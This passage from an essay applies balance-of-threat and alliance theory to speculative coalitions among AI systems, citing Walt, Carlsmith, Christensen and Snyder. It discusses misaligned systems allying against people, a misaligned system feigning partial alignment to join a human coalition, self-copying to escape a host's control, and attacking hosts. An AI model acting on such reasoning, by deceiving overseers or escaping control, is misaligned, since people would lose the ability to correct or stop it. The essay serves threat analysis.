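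In July 2026, OpenAI's agents organised themselves quickly once they had a shared channel, which fits the claim about communication. But they already had the same goal, so the incident doesn't show that fast communication can reconcile systems with opposed goals.

### Would some systems side with people?

A commenter on the essay replied that Ruthenis had chosen too easy a target. Some AI systems will probably be partly aligned, meaning that they share some human goals, and they could form a coalition around those goals. Misaligned systems might then join forces to oppose it. The commenter compared this to the Second World War, with the Allies united by democracy and the Axis held together only by necessity. Ruthenis conceded that the essay had not addressed the strongest argument of this kind, but maintained that many people do hold the weaker one.

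The wartime comparison is weaker than the argument itself. The Soviet Union fought alongside Britain and the United States from 1941, so a common attachment to democracy can't explain that alliance. In *Testing theories of alliance formation*, Walt attributes the alliance to a shared awareness that Germany's aggression made it more dangerous than its power alone suggested. His explanation is more hopeful for people, because an AI system would not have to share any human values to side with them, only to fear another AI system more. The harder problem for a coalition around humanity is that a misaligned system could join it by pretending to be partly aligned.

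The same commenter disputes the history behind the story of the tribe, saying that European colonisers mostly raced and fought each other, rarely cooperated, and had different tribes on different sides. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised ended up better off for this, and the commenter answered that results varied a great deal. For example, the Cherokee did much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and the choice of colonial ally seems to have been part of the reason. So rivalry among the strong can help the weak, though this example only compares the Cherokee with tribes that fared very badly.

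Another commenter doubts that the systems would have much chance to conspire, because much commercial software handles one request at a time and then forgets it. An AI model used this way might check a patient's treatment plan and, milliseconds later, a building's structure. It would not know who had sent either request or whether anyone was watching, and a version trimmed for speed would have no spare computing time for plotting. This is a good description of a safer way to use AI, but it doesn't cover agents that work for hours with files, notes and network access. The commenter is in effect proposing to keep AI systems far apart by giving them no memory and no way to communicate.

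A comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* raises a more basic objection. Like Goldstein, the commenter starts from the idea that war is usually worse for both sides than a deal, but finds it plausible that AI systems would compromise with us, since different goals alone don't normally cause wars. Ruthenis could accept nearly all of this, because Ruthenis's essay argues that people may not be able to negotiate well enough to be included in a deal. Goldstein's doubts about whether either side could trust the other also apply.

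Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, leaves open whether misaligned AI systems would ally with each other. He expects those that seek power to compete with people and with one another, but thinks they might also cooperate. He thinks copies of one system may coordinate much better than human groups do, and he can imagine systems with fairly different objectives working together against people. He also expects misaligned systems to face stronger opponents than today's, partly because people will have their own AI tools for detecting and stopping misaligned behaviour.

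His most useful point is that people could lose power in either case. No single person or institution rules the world, and humans compete with each other constantly, but chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them. AI systems could likewise balance against one another for decades while people lost control of everything important. Rivalry between them protects people only if some of them need human help or care about human interests.

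### What if a system can change its neighbours?

A state doesn't choose its neighbours, which makes proximity a convenient explanation for its alliances. Finland's nearness to Russia, for example, can't be a result of its foreign policy. Among AI systems, nearness may cause cooperation or result from it. Two developers that trust each other may decide to share a site, and a system able to copy itself might move closer to its allies. A researcher who found that neighbouring systems cooperated could not conclude that nearness was the cause unless somebody had assigned the neighbours, as Vaid did.

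Walt's threatened states can balance or bandwagon, but a threatened AI system might also be able to move. In the table, the host's proximity of 1.0 reflects the system's complete dependence on the host's machines. If copies elsewhere reduced this to below about 0.3, humanity would become the greatest threat, although humanity itself had not changed. A system can get further from one company by moving, but it will have much more trouble getting away from people in general, because every new host is on some government's land.

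For now, developers make nearly all of these moves, for reasons such as price and chip supply. When Anthropic shifts work between Amazon, Google and SpaceX, it changes which company could switch off a given copy of Claude. Any system that chose allies by proximity would have to keep revising its choice as its developer signed new contracts. It might reasonably give more weight to things that change slowly, such as who makes the chips and which governments can seize them.

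### Would a checkerboard form?

Walt's checkerboard works only if some pairs of actors are not neighbours. Imagine four states in a row, from A to D, each at odds with the states next to it. A and C share an enemy in B, and B and D share one in C, so the four form two camps. But if three AI systems share one file store, each is next to both of the others. The enemy of A's enemy is then also A's neighbour, so the three can't be split into two camps with neighbours always on opposite sides. The same problem arises in any closed loop with an odd number of actors.

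Loops of this kind may already exist. Anthropic and Google both rent machines from SpaceX, which develops Grok. If sharing a host counts as a border, Claude, Gemini and Grok all border one another, and none of them has a natural ally based on location. If every system were near every other, no checkerboard of alliances could form.

That is probably too simple, because access boundaries still keep most systems apart. Permissions could create a checkerboard pattern, in which each system opposes any system that can reach its files and is friendly towards any that can reach that rival's files. But an administrator can change a permission in a minute, so the pattern might not last long enough for alliances to form.

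Nearness did not automatically make states enemies either. *Kautilya's Arthashastra* (2016), a modern study of the treatise, stresses that Kautilya did not class every neighbour as an enemy. He considered geography, the neighbour's intentions and the elements of its state, such as its treasury and army. Neighbours could be hostile, friendly or subservient, though those of equal power were normally hostile. "Subservient neighbour" describes a hosted model better than "enemy" does.

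### Would an attack on a host bring in everyone else?

The ranking treats the host and humanity as separate actors, but an attack on one could bring in the other. Suppose a system opposed its host and the world's governments came to the host's aid. The combined opponent would have humanity's power and the host's proximity and capability, giving a threat of $1.0 \times 1.0 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, more than three times that of the host alone. A system that expected this response would have a strong reason not to attack its host, even if it ranked the host first among its threats.

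*Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) examines when an attack on one country draws in its allies. It begins with two opposite mistakes that states make when there are several great powers. In chain-ganging, allies tie themselves together so tightly that one reckless member drags the others into its war, as happened in 1914. In buck-passing, each state leaves others to stop the aggressor, as Britain, France and the Soviet Union did in the late 1930s.

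Christensen and Snyder explain the difference by what leaders believed about attack and defence. Before 1914, leaders expected a quick victory for the attacker, so an ally that received no immediate help might be defeated within weeks. After the trench warfare of 1914 to 1918, they expected attackers to make slow progress and thought they could safely wait. Both beliefs were almost exactly wrong. The stakes seem to have mattered less. Christensen and Snyder argue that Austria-Hungary's fate in 1914 was no more important to the European military balance than Czechoslovakia's in 1938, but only the first crisis led straight to a general war.

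If the same thing happened with AI, the response to an attack on a host would depend on how fast people expected the attack to succeed. Governments that thought an AI system could take over a large company's network in hours would have reason to step in at once. If they thought the company's defences would hold, they might leave it to cope alone, and its competitors might quietly welcome the damage. Recent results such as those on the Zero Energy range could make governments more likely to step in at once, although that range had no human defenders.

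The comparison has two weak points. The allies Christensen and Snyder described were roughly equal and needed each other to survive, whereas no government depends that much on a single data-centre company. Christensen and Snyder also took Europe's checkerboard geography as fixed, and AI systems may not have such a geography. However, a government has a reason to defend a host because the machines are on its own territory and attacking them is a crime. Russia had no such reason to defend France.

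### Can balance-of-threat theory be tested?

It's easy to argue that a system would fear its host, and almost as easy to argue that it would fear humanity. The problem comes from Walt's theory, because unless researchers fix the weights of its four components in advance, they can look at an alliance that has already formed and then decide which component must have mattered most. Walt concedes that threat is hard to measure, but he pointed out in 1988 that the balance of power is too. The political scientist Robert Powell describes a wider problem in international relations, where people who try to formalise familiar arguments, such as the claim that anarchy leads states to balance, find them seriously incomplete.

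The best-known attack on the theory is *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs* (Vasquez 1997). It applies a standard from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos to realism, Waltz and Walt's tradition. Scientists often revise a theory when the evidence goes against it. The revision counts as progress if it also predicts something new that turns out to be true. A research programme is degenerating if its revisions repeatedly do no more than explain away the awkward evidence.

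Waltz predicted that states would balance against power. Walt found that they balanced against threat, and called his theory a refinement of Waltz's. In *The Power of Power Politics*, Vasquez replies that Walt's evidence refuted Waltz, and that calling the finding "balance of threat" made the refutation sound like support. Schweller then argued that states often bandwagon, or join the stronger side, and presented this as realism too. Vasquez complains that realists could now claim support whether states balanced against power, balanced against threats or bandwagoned. He also cites research finding that governments in Egypt and other developing countries often chose allies more to meet domestic needs than to counter foreign threats.

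In *The Progressive Power of Realism*, Walt (1997) answers that historians and philosophers of science have largely rejected Lakatos's model. He also says that Vasquez mistakes ordinary disagreements among realists for signs of decay and ignores much of the relevant research. According to Vasquez, Walt also claimed to have offered new facts, such as the failure of Eastern European states to balance against Germany and the Soviet Union in the 1930s. Vasquez does not count these as new because he sees them as more examples of the failure to balance against power that the theory was invented to explain.

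Vasquez has the stronger argument about Waltz. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009) summarises a later review essay, which also concluded that strong versions of balance-of-power theory are inconsistent with the evidence. But Vasquez's main complaint is about realism as a family of theories, and he accepts that any one version can be shown to be false. Balance-of-threat theory would be seriously weakened if states regularly allied with the power that threatened them most, provided that researchers had measured the threat before they looked at the alliances.

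The scores in the table allow such a test for the host and the rival. The host scores higher on all four components, so it ranks above the rival under any set of positive weights. If a system with those neighbours allied with its host against the rival, the theory would have failed. The same test isn't possible for the host and humanity. Humanity has more power and the host has more proximity, so an alliance against either could fit the theory, depending on the weights.

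Applying the theory to AI makes this problem worse. Walt could at least measure proximity in miles. For an AI system, a researcher could measure it by latency, bandwidth, access boundaries or dependence, and the choice can change which of two neighbours is nearer. Somebody who wanted to defend the theory could therefore change the measure as well as the weights. Researchers who asked an agent to choose between a near ally and a distant one would have to fix the measure before they began. If the two possible allies also had the same power, capability and intent, the weights would no longer matter.
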